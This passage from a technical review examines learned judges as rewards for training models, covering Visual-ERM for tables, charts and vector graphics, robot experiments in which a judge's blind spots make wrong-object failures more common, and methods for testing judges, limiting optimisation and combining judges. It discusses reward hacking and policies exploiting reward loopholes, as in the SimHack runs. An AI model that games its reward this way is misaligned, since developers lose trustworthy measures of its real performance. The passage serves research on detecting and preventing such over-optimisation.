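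Visual-ERM's standard for a serious error therefore comes mostly from GPT-5-mini. The checks could remove false entries but not add errors that GPT-5-mini had missed. If GPT-5-mini often missed small decimal points, Visual-ERM would have learned to miss them too.

To get a reward, the trainer adds up the severities on an output's list and divides by the largest such total in the batch for that task. For an output that renders,

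reward = 1 + (1 − total severity / largest total in the batch).

An output that does not render gets 0, so the broken markup among the four rollouts from the start of this report gets 0. Suppose the largest severity total in the batch is 12. The correct table then gets 2.0. If the misplaced header and the wrong digit are both errors of severity 3, those tables get 1.75 each, whereas TEDS penalised a lost span four times as heavily as a wrong digit.

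The GRPO advantages are +0.78 for the correct table, +0.47 for each of the two flawed ones and −1.72 for the broken one. Training therefore reinforces the wrong digit as long as the group contains a failed render. Without the broken table, the advantages would be +1.41 for the correct table and −0.71 for each flawed one. Liu and colleagues found that the policy soon learned to write markup that renders, so this problem should fade early in a run.

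### How many errors the judge finds

Liu and colleagues also built VC-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,335 image pairs with lists of their differences, including 298 pairs of tables. It scores judges by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the judge reports. On tables, Visual-ERM scored 56.4 out of 100 under strict matching. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.0 before the fine-tuning, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 35.7, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best proprietary model they tested, scored 48.1.

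Visual-ERM is clearly better at finding errors than much larger general models, but it still makes many mistakes. If it misses real errors as often as it reports false ones, its score of 56.4 means it missed 44% of the real errors, and 44% of the errors it reported did not match a real one. However, the reward uses only the total severity of the errors, which for tables had a correlation of 0.75 with the benchmark's total. Only about a fifth of the benchmark's table errors are numeric, so a judge could miss most wrong numbers and still get a respectable score.

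GPT-5-mini was one of three models that drafted the benchmark's error lists, and in the main results it also matched reported errors to those lists, although the paper states that it labelled only the training data and had no role in evaluation. The choice of matching model seems to matter little, because Visual-ERM's average strict score was 42.1 with GPT-5-mini and between 40.8 and 43.0 with three other models. Using GPT-5-mini to draft the lists could favour a judge trained on its labels, although human reviewers corrected them. Neither concern affects the training results, which come from other benchmarks.

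### Results on tables, charts and vector graphics

VinciCoder-8B, the second starting policy in this table, is a model that had already had supervised training in writing code for pictures.

| Task and starting policy | Before | TEDS reward | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | – | 76.1 | 78.0 |
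| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | – | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Vector graphics, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | – | 86.3 | 91.6 |

Each table figure is the average of seven scores. Six are from TEDS, structure-only TEDS and edit-distance similarity, each measured on two versions of OmniDocBench, a document-parsing benchmark. The seventh is the pass rate on olmOCR-bench's table tests, which come from the developers of olmOCR 2.

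The policy trained on DINO got worse on all seven scores. The policy trained on TEDS has a lower average than the untrained model only because its edit-distance similarity fell, from 76.8 to 68.4 on one version of OmniDocBench and from 73.1 to 64.7 on the other. Part of that fall may be a harmless change of notation, but Liu and colleagues do not say what changed. The policy's other five scores averaged 78.1, up from 77.6. With Visual-ERM, the same five scores averaged 80.3. The Visual-ERM policy also scored higher on TEDS than the policy trained on TEDS, by 81.4 to 79.2 on the first version of the benchmark.

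On the olmOCR-bench tables, training with TEDS scored slightly higher than training with the visual judge, at 78.6 against 78.1. These tests check whether particular cells are in the right place, which matters more to someone who needs the figures than what the other six scores measure. But the half-point difference is too small to matter, and two other runs with this kind of judge scored 79.4 and 79.0, one with a judge trained only on tables and the other without the bonus for rendering. For tables, the trained visual judge was far better than DINO and moderately better than TEDS at overall similarity, but no better than TEDS on the tests of individual cells.

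TEDS may also work better as a reward in a different training setup. *DocPO* (Wang and colleagues) used a weighted version of it as the reward and raised the TEDS score on OmniDocBench tables from 89.3 to 91.7. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller policy than Liu and colleagues did, but they first fine-tuned it on 490,000 document pages, then used 206,000 tables for reinforcement learning, including 86,000 with careful manual annotation. Liu and colleagues started from a general model and used 40,000 table pictures. The quality of the references could explain some of the difference.

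Starting from the same policy, training with DINO raised the chart score by 6.5 points and training with Visual-ERM raised it by 8.4. Much of the improvement came from more programs running successfully. When the task was to reproduce a given chart, the share of working programs rose from 82.2% to 90.8% with DINO and 92.5% with Visual-ERM. Assuming failed programs were scored as zero, the average score among working charts rose from 82.4 to 84.3 with DINO and 85.9 with Visual-ERM. Half of the chart score is a grade from a GPT model, which might share preferences with GPT-5-mini, but Visual-ERM also scored higher than DINO on the half computed by a program, by 74.4 to 71.1.

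For vector graphics, training with DINO as the reward lowered SSIM from 81.1 to 76.9 while CLIP similarity stayed about the same, so the drawings kept their overall likeness but became less accurate. Training with Visual-ERM improved both measures. However, Rodriguez and colleagues considerably reduced pixel error by training on DreamSim alone, so an embedding reward can make drawings more accurate.

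The judge's list of errors can also improve a model's output without further training. When Qwen3-VL-8B revised its charts three times using Visual-ERM's comments, its average score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, nearly as large a gain as reinforcement learning produced. Revising without the judge lowered the score to 65.7. Reinforcement learning followed by three rounds of revision gave 81.1, and a fourth round gave 80.7.

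### Whether the weaker rewards were hacked

Liu and colleagues blame reward hacking for the poor results of the rewards other than Visual-ERM. Their main evidence is a set of training runs on charts in which a text-based reward and the DINO reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while the Visual-ERM reward kept rising.

A reward that levels off is weak evidence of hacking. In the clearest cases of over-optimisation described earlier, the proxy reward kept rising while quality fell. A reward can level off because it is near its maximum, as DINO similarity can be while a chart still has visible errors. The policy then stops learning but does not necessarily get worse, and the policy trained on DINO did produce better charts than before.

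The rising curve is also hard to interpret. The Visual-ERM reward divides each severity total by the largest in the batch, so if every total fell by half, the reward would stay the same. A rise could mean either that typical outputs improved relative to the worst one or that the policy found errors the judge misses. *CharTide* (2026), which also trains a model to write chart code, treats the continued increase in reward per working chart as proof that no hacking occurred. That increase shows the policy did more than write code that runs more often, but the policy could still be over-optimising, since the reward per chart is a proxy.

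For tables, Liu and colleagues note that the TEDS reward rose steadily in training while TEDS on the benchmark hardly changed, and they suspect that the policy learned a shortcut. But because the reward and the benchmark use the same metric, a policy that had learned to exploit TEDS should also get high TEDS scores on new tables. The gap seems more likely to come from overfitting, or from training references that follow different conventions from the benchmark's.

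The table run with DINO is the best candidate for real harm from a reward, because the average fell by 11.5 points. Without a curve of table quality during the run, we cannot tell whether quality first rose, as in over-optimisation, or fell from the start. No one tracked an independent measure of quality under Visual-ERM to the point where it declined. The results therefore show that the judge was useful for one training run of a certain length, but not how much further a policy could be optimised against it before quality declined. Training on tables did little damage to other abilities, as the policy averaged 78.1 on five sets of questions about charts and documents, compared with 78.3 before.

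The paper concludes that fine-grained visual rewards are "both necessary and sufficient" for training models that turn pictures into code, but its own results show that they aren't necessary, since DINO improved charts and TEDS improved the olmOCR-bench tables. Visual-ERM's score alone, without the rendering bonus, raised the table average to 79.0. This shows that such a reward can be sufficient for an improvement, but not that it is enough to make tables correct.

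It is also unclear how much of Visual-ERM's advantage comes from looking at images. Visual-ERM has eight billion parameters, task-specific training and labels from a stronger model. The DINO model has 0.3 billion parameters and no training in finding errors in tables, and TEDS is a formula. A language model trained on the same labels might have done as well by reading the markup. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that including visual evidence in a reward does not always reduce hacking. In its experiments on questions about images, such a reward increased hacking when a program checked the evidence by matching keywords, and reduced it when a vision-language model judged the meaning.

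### Other comparisons on tables

Ling and colleagues, whose *Table2LaTeX-RL* reward combines table structure with a fixed formula for image similarity, also tested the two parts separately. They used a three-billion-parameter policy and 361 complex tables:

| Reward used in training | Image similarity | TEDS |
|---|---|---|
| none (supervised training only) | 0.581 | 0.848 |
| structure | 0.593 | 0.861 |
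| image similarity | 0.606 | 0.861 |
| both | 0.615 | 0.867 |

The image reward raised TEDS as much as the structure reward did, even though TEDS compares text. Comparing images can therefore help without a learned judge, at least when both images come from the same LaTeX compiler. In a human evaluation, people chose the closest of four renderings for each of 100 complex tables, and a table could have more than one winner. The final policy received 70 votes and the supervised one 56, but the evaluation did not compare the different rewards.

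*CSPO* tested this combined reward on different data and found no consistent advantage over a reward of TEDS plus successful compilation. Its main measure is the share of tables that compile and have no error in structure, content or style. On CSPO's own test set, the structure-and-image reward reached 40.4% with a three-billion-parameter policy and 51.1% with a seven-billion-parameter one, compared with 42.0% and 50.6% for the TEDS-based reward. Across three test sets and both model sizes, the structure-and-image reward scored lower on the main measure in five of six comparisons, usually by about a point, but higher on structure alone in five of six. Its structural half ignores the text in the cells, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using images.

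A judge that reads text worked better than either. When GPT-4o compared each component of the LaTeX code with the reference and each score affected only the relevant tokens, the shares rose to 45.2% and 53.0%. GPT-4o also did the final grading, which might favour this policy, but for the smaller model three other graders also rated it above the policy trained on TEDS and compilation. Applying each score only to the relevant tokens mattered more than the source of the scores. When *CSPO* simply added the judge's scores to the overall reward, the smaller policy reached 42.2%, almost the same as without them.

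### A judge that sees both the markup and the picture

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier trained judge for tables in *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report*. The judge receives the original image, the policy's markup and the rendered result, and predicts whether the markup reconstructs the table correctly. They trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect tables, with some of the incorrect ones made by altering references and others produced by their own fine-tuned model. The reward combines the judge's score with a rule-based check, and the policy can train on tables without references.

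Because the judge can access the markup, it can detect a lost span that the rendered image does not show, which Visual-ERM cannot do. But this access also lets the policy influence the judge through comments and other invisible text.

The evidence for this visual reward is thin. On a set of complex tables, MonkeyOCR v1.5 scored 90.9, compared with 88.4 for MinerU2.5 and 81.7 for PaddleOCR-VL. On simple tables it scored 92.6, slightly below MinerU2.5 at 93.3. Zhang and colleagues credit the reward with the lead over PaddleOCR-VL on the complex tables. However, the systems also differ in their models and training data, and their report has no comparison with a version of MonkeyOCR v1.5 trained without the reward. A system trained with this reward can score very well, but these results don't show how much the reward contributed.

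### The case for staying with text

OCRia-1 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that visual rewards are necessary. Rangapur and colleagues trained it with rewards that compare text, not images, with a reference. In October 2026 it scored higher than eight other systems on all four benchmarks they used. On tables from ParseBench's business documents, it scored 0.92 against 0.89 for the next-best system. On PulseBench-Tab, a set of tables in nine languages, it scored 0.84 against 0.82. Its lead on charts was larger, at 0.85 against 0.66, but the task was to write out a chart's data, not redraw the chart.

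This shows that a leading document parser can be trained without an image comparison, but not that its text rewards work better than visual ones would have. Rangapur and colleagues did not train the same model with a visual reward or compare their model with the policy trained with Visual-ERM.

*DocPO* criticises MonkeyOCR v1.5 for using a separate visual judge that needs its own data and computing power and handles only tables. Visual-ERM addresses part of this criticism by using one judge for tables, charts and vector graphics. A judge trained on all three produced a better table policy than one trained on tables alone, with averages of 79.5 and 78.6. Visual-ERM was also nearly as fast as TEDS, taking 0.17 hours per training step compared with 0.15. DINO, which had to process each image in several pieces, took 0.24 hours.

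But those times do not include making 340,000 labelled pairs or fine-tuning the judge on them three times. The judge was also not trained on running text or separate formulas, both of which *DocPO* covers. The objection is still reasonable for a team that already has good references, but much weaker for a team with many untranscribed pictures, because producing references also costs money.

### Which reward suits which task

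For tables of words and numbers with reliable references, text comparison is the best default. It did as well as the trained visual judge on individual cells, is easier to set up and can detect structure that is not visible in the picture. A trained visual judge is better for pictures without references, and may be worth adding when layout matters. DINO similarity should not be the only reward for tables. The evidence against it comes from just one run, but that run showed large losses in every score. When the output is LaTeX and must look like the original, Ling and colleagues' results support adding a simple image formula to a structural reward, though the gain may not carry over to other data.

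Comparing images helps more clearly with charts, and even DINO brought most of the gain. Rules that extract data and labels from the plotting code are still useful because they are precise, but they can miss obvious visual faults. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) shows a chart with overlapping text that got full marks from such rules, and it adds a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model as a second judge. *Breaking the SFT Plateau* (2025) trains on the textual reward first, then adds a visual one in a shorter second stage. A text reward is enough when the goal is to recover a chart's data rather than redraw the chart.

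Usually only the appearance of a vector graphic matters, so a visual reward is the natural choice. Visual-ERM did best in the only direct comparison with DINO. Pixel scores have also worked well and need no labelled errors, so they are worth trying before building a judge.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet trained the same policy against each kind of reward with the same data and KL budget, and measured the results by a standard independent of all the rewards. Such an experiment is feasible for tables.

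The comparison would use pictures generated from markup, as olmOCR 2 did. Copies of one policy would each train against one of four rewards: TEDS on standardised markup, DINO similarity, a visual judge such as Visual-ERM, or a judge that reads only markup but learned from the same labelled errors as the visual judge. All runs would use the same pictures, number of rollouts and training settings, and each reward would have several runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

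The gold reward would be the share of cells with exactly the right text under the right headers. People would also compare a random sample of outputs with the originals, including some from real scans, where a judge may fail differently. The experimenters would save each policy at the same KL distances, for example 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats, and continue training until the gold reward fell or the budget ran out. Since the same number of nats can represent very different changes, they should compare each policy's highest gold reward as well as its score at each distance.

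The test set would need to be fairly large. If one policy gets 60% of tables entirely right and another gets 63%, testing each on 2,000 tables is barely enough to tell them apart, because the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Using the same tables for both should reduce that error. If the judge that reads markup did as well as the visual one, the labelled errors would explain Visual-ERM's lead better than the images would.

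## Testing a judge before training against it

Developers commonly trust a learned judge if it scores good outputs above bad ones and the policy's success rate rises during training. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues showed that both can happen while the policy learns to make a particular mistake more often. They worked with robots, but the reweighting that causes this can also favour a table with a wrong digit. A developer can test for the problem before training, using a few hundred outputs from the untrained policy.

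In their simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The judge was Robometer, a vision-language model that receives the instruction and eight camera frames and returns the probability that the robot succeeded. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails to open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper one out by more than 2 cm. Luo and colleagues measured this from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which Robometer never received. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points:

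| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| How far the middle drawer really opened | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five runs trained against Robometer increased both successes and wrong-object failures. Anyone who watched only the success rate would have thought that training was going well. With the same task and training method, a reward based on the drawer's true position left wrong-object failures almost unchanged, so the judge was responsible for their increase.

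### What a high AUROC can hide

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a judge separates good outputs from bad. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

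Most of the failures were easy to recognise, however. Of 512 attempts, 88 succeeded, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 failed in other ways, mostly with little progress. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against these other failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

(352/424) · 0.914 + (72/424) · 0.539 = 0.850.

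Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The invented table judge had an AUROC of 0.875 even though it scored plausible errors at 0.72 and correct tables at 0.70. A useful test therefore has to evaluate the judge on each kind of failure separately.

### Score deliberately bad answers

The easiest test to run doesn't need a policy. A developer takes a few hundred pictures of tables with reliable markup and has a program make bad versions of each table. The program might empty the table, pad it with repeated rows, move correct figures into the wrong cells or change one digit. The judge should score each bad version clearly below the correct table for the same picture. Tests of this kind led to the rule that a reward term with nothing to compare must return zero.

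Comparing the bad versions with each other is also useful. Rangapur and colleagues point out that a model penalised only for unclosed table tags scores better by leaving out a table than by cutting it short.

Another test keeps the output and changes what it should match. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore recorded attempts at opening a middle drawer, this time with the instruction to open the top drawer. Attempts that had opened the top drawer by mistake now matched the instruction, but they averaged 0.60, while those that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75. With the instruction to pick up a cup, every kind of attempt averaged below 0.02. Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

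An equivalent test for a table judge pairs a correct transcription with a picture of another table that has the same layout but different numbers. If the score is barely lower than it was with the original picture, the judge is rewarding plausible tables rather than accurate ones.

If the judge scores none of 200 empty tables above their correct versions, the true rate of this error is probably below 1.5%. But these tests cover only the mistakes that someone thought of.

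### Sort the starting policy's own failures

Samples from the starting policy show what other mistakes it makes and how often. The developer should draw several rollouts for each of about 100 pictures, using the training prompt and sampling settings. They should then label each rollout as correct or by its main fault, such as a changed digit, a misplaced header, a missing or invented row, or broken markup. If the pictures come from known markup, a program can do most of the labelling by comparing cells. Otherwise people have to do it, but the number of rollouts is manageable. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts for each check, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

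The types of mistake should be narrow. If "wrong text" covers both garbled words and changed digits, the judge's low scores for garbled words can hide its high scores for changed digits. Rare types need more samples, since a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 500.

### Compare each type with the outputs it could replace

Under weak optimisation, a type of output becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outputs it could replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the right comparison was with the average for all attempts. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. They became more common by replacing low-scoring attempts, even though successes averaged slightly higher, at 0.64. In five runs from a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues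 compared attempts from the same starting situations before and after training. After training, 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

Their stacking task shows why the choice of comparison matters. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a similar red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the right cube. The prediction therefore depended on which of these two outcomes scored higher. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

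| Arrangement | Score, decoy stacked | Score, right cube stacked | Predicted increase in decoy stacks? | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cube in first position, similar red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Right cube in second position, similar red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Right cube in first position, decoy of either colour | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |

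In the first arrangement, training against Robometer more than tripled decoy stacks, while training with a reward for true success eliminated them. In the second arrangement, where only the positions of the two cubes are swapped, training against Robometer eliminated decoy stacks. Comparing decoy stacks with all attempts, which averaged 0.34, would have wrongly predicted an increase in the second arrangement.

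In the third arrangement, Robometer still preferred the decoy when it was red, but strongly preferred the correct cube when the decoy was blue. The policy chose the same position for both colours, so the outcome depended on Robometer's combined preference across the two. Predicting it correctly required some knowledge of how the policy chooses, which may be harder to get for a language model.

When a table model is trained with GRPO, each rollout's score should be compared with those of other rollouts for the same picture, since GRPO compares only those. On a dense picture where most rollouts fail, a table with one wrong digit might score 0.50 against the picture's average of 0.40, so training would reinforce it. Comparing it with an average of 0.65 over all pictures would make the same table seem harmless. The developer should therefore subtract each picture's average score before averaging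 by type.

The test also needs to compare the judge's scores for mistakes with its scores for correct tables. In the earlier three-outcome example, mistakes that scored slightly below correct tables became rarer again as optimisation got stronger, while mistakes that scored slightly above them became the most common outcome.

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages, so someone should also inspect the top-scoring outputs. Robometer scored about 21,000 recorded attempts by the second starting policy and policies trained from it, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues let the policy choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that led to different movements. GRPO concentrated the policy on the highest-scoring patterns. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and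 successes fell from 12 to 4.

The rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of the main studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. This is strong evidence for the rule, but the studies covered only two tasks, and eight of them used Robometer in some form. The rule is less reliable at predicting the size of the increase. When the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the increase in reward during training, they calculated a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the measured rise was 10.2. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that first appears during training.

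The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true drawer position | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear despite the uncertainty about its size. On videos of the untrained policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so testing on real footage would have given the same warning.

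### Run best-of-n with a measure the judge does not see

Best-of-n sampling then tests the effect of selecting outputs by the judge's score. The developer draws 64 rollouts for each of a few hundred pictures, has the judge score them all once, and picks the highest-scoring rollout from random subsets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64. The developer then scores these picks with an independent measure, such as the share of cells with the right text under the right headers. If that measure falls as the subsets grow while the judge's score keeps rising, the judge isn't reliable enough for even this much optimisation.

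*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends testing how well a judge picks the best sample from the policy to be trained. The paper reports that higher accuracy on preference pairs need not lead to a better choice among n outputs, so a test of pair accuracy can't replace this one. Retraining a judge on verified outputs from the policy improved its choice of image captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

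Best-of-64 sampling reaches a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and it can select only what that policy writes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows that a policy's behaviour can change a lot with further training. It collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of a policy's rollouts were exploiting one. Policies that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point than policies that did so less often. Others that rarely exploited it at first discovered the exploit during training and quickly came to use it more. The order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate all affected the timing.

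Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of this process. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict when a larger model would reach the halfway point under new training settings. The median relative error was 11.3%. But the simulator needs earlier runs and a detector for the exploit, so it can't reveal an unknown weakness. A judge that passes every test before training still needs monitoring during the run.

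### Why benchmark scores are not enough

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward models' results on published benchmarks and the performance of policies trained against them. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to different policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) investigated which test designs predict policy performance better. They chose mathematics, where it is clear whether an answer is correct, and tested 14 reward models with two policies of seven and eight billion parameters.

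For each reward model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 on 500 problems. They fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to the reward model's score and to the true accuracy, and then computed

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the accuracy curve).

If γ is 0, the score matches the accuracy throughout. Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of over-optimisation, but it measures any gap between the curves, so it can be large even if accuracy never falls. Even so, γ was closely related to how well the reward models worked in best-of-64 sampling and PPO training.

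Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers for each reward model, so they looked for a cheaper test that predicts it. They compared 16 designs, all of which ask whether a reward model scores correct answers above wrong ones. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the test score explains, for seven of the designs with one of the policies:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² |
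|---|---|---|
| one written by a person | one from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| the same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | one from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| rewritten by GPT-4o | one from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| rewritten by GPT-4o | three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| rewritten by GPT-4o | three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
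| rewritten by GPT-4o | nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| three from randomly chosen models | three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The mathematics section of RewardBench, a popular benchmark, has the worst design. It compares correct solutions written by humans with wrong ones written by machines. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by responding to length or style without checking the mathematics. Making the correct and wrong answers more similar in length and style removes that shortcut.

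Using several wrong answers makes the test more like real optimisation, where one overrated output can win. In the one-to-nine design, the reward model passes only if it scores the correct answer above all nine wrong ones. If errors are independent, a reward model that gets 90% of individual comparisons right passes 39% of the time, and one that gets 99% right passes 91% of the time. The low r² for the three restyled answers shows that the wrong answers must differ in more than style.

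The benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One had an r² of almost 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark solely to predict γ. Their PPO comparisons covered only nine or ten reward models for each policy, so some of the difference may be due to chance. For code, a similar test predicted best-of-16 results better than two existing benchmarks did, but the results for safety were less clear.

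These findings suggest giving a table judge one correct table and several wrong ones for each picture. The wrong tables should come from different models, including the starting policy, and have about the same length and formatting as the correct one.

Ordinary accuracy also treats every ranking mistake as equally serious. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy and finds that an output scored below the starting policy's average generally does not become more likely, even if the score is wrong. This agrees with the rule from the drawer experiments. The paper then adjusts ranking accuracy for the harm each mistake is likely to do. The adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

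If a judge explains its verdicts, the explanations are worth testing too. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy alone was a poor predictor of how well trained policies performed, while a score that also required a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with their performance on one benchmark. For a judge such as Visual-ERM, this would mean checking that the errors it lists are really in the table.

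### Repairing a judge that fails the test

Weaker optimisation only delays the problem. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the frames the judge scores. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, puts every object the instruction does not name back in its original position, and renders the frames again. Robometer scores the new frames with the original instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt no longer looks like progress.

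| Attempts by the starting policy | Score on original frames | Score on re-rendered frames |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Wrong-object failures | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| All attempts | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Wrong-object failures now scored below the average attempt, so by the rule, training should not make them more common. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true drawer position. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the physical robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials. Wrong-object failures still increased when Luo and colleagues re-rendered the frames without moving any objects back, so it was the reset that limited the increase.

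Another, simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. It failed on the drawer task because the starting policy had also moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Scoring the starting policy's successes with the rule before training would have revealed the problem.

In this method, Robometer still judges an attempt against an instruction, while a re-rendering reward for tables compares the attempt with a picture of the goal. The second rendering only removes changes that should not earn credit. The method needs a scene that a program can reset, so it works in a simulator but not on recordings of a real robot. It also relies on some objects being irrelevant to the task, whereas every cell in a table matters.

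Training the judge on labelled mistakes is a more practical fix for tables. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on outcomes recorded by the simulator. On attempts by the second starting policy, it gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Policies trained against it improved their success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also recommend including examples of the right action on the wrong object when training a judge. For tables, the equivalent would be tidy, complete tables with one wrong digit or header, preferably written by the starting policy. The retrained judge needs the same tests on new pictures, because it may have learned to recognise only the examples it saw.

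## Limiting the optimisation and watching the run

A judge can pass every test before training and still overrate outputs that appear only during training. A developer can reduce this risk by optimising less or making the score harder to exploit, but needs independent measurements to see whether it worked.

### Setting a KL budget and stopping in time

A sample from the starting policy gives a first estimate of how far to optimise. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that when the best policy under a KL penalty maximises a judge's score r, the average of any other measure q changes by

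change in q = Cov(q, w), with w = exp(r/β) / (average of exp(r/β)).

The covariance and the average are taken over the starting policy's outputs for one picture, so a developer can compute them without training. In the earlier three-outcome example, suppose q is 1 for a correct table and 0 otherwise. The formula predicts a gain of 41 percentage points at β = 0.1 but only 1 point at β = 0.01, so the developer would start near β = 0.1, which corresponds to about 1.1 nats.

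The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.01, a rollout that scores 0.1 higher than another gets 22,000 times its weight, so a single rollout can determine the estimate. Real training also falls short of the ideal. On safety and summarisation tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain for its KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO gained clearly less. A GRPO run may therefore need more nats to reach the same judge score, so the predicted score at the peak is a better guide than the predicted KL.

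A KL budget is most useful as a backstop. Its size can follow the earlier rule based on the number of comparisons, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless change from a ruined table. Lambert's *Over Optimization* notes that a very large KL divergence can point to a bug or a broken model, which is reason enough to log it.

The main stopping rule should use a measure of quality that the judge does not influence. The trainer saves the policy at regular intervals, measures each checkpoint on the same held-out pictures, and goes back to the best one once quality has clearly fallen. The best of 20 noisy measurements usually overstates that checkpoint's quality, so the chosen checkpoint needs a final test on new pictures.

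### Combining several judges

If several judges make different mistakes, the policy has to find outputs that fool most of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of k judges:

- mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- variance penalty: mean − c · (variance of the k scores)

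Suppose three judges all give a correct table 0.70, and give a table with a wrong digit 0.95, 0.60 and 0.61. Ranking by the mean puts the incorrect table first, at 0.72, while ranking by the minimum puts it second, at 0.60. Subtracting c times the variance from the mean gives the incorrect table 0.707 if c = 0.5 and 0.694 if c = 1, so only the larger coefficient puts the correct table first. A coefficient that worked for other judges may therefore be far too small for scores between 0 and 1. If all three judges miss the wrong digit and give that table 0.72, all three methods rank it first.

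Coste and colleagues trained five small judges that differed only in their random seeds, and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 outputs, neither taking the minimum of the judges' scores nor penalising their variance led to over-optimisation. Taking the mean did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In PPO training, the minimum and the variance penalty still needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

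These results suggested that ensembles could practically eliminate over-optimisation, but in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) soon reported less favourable results using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times as a judge. The 25 judges were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but when two judges from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time.

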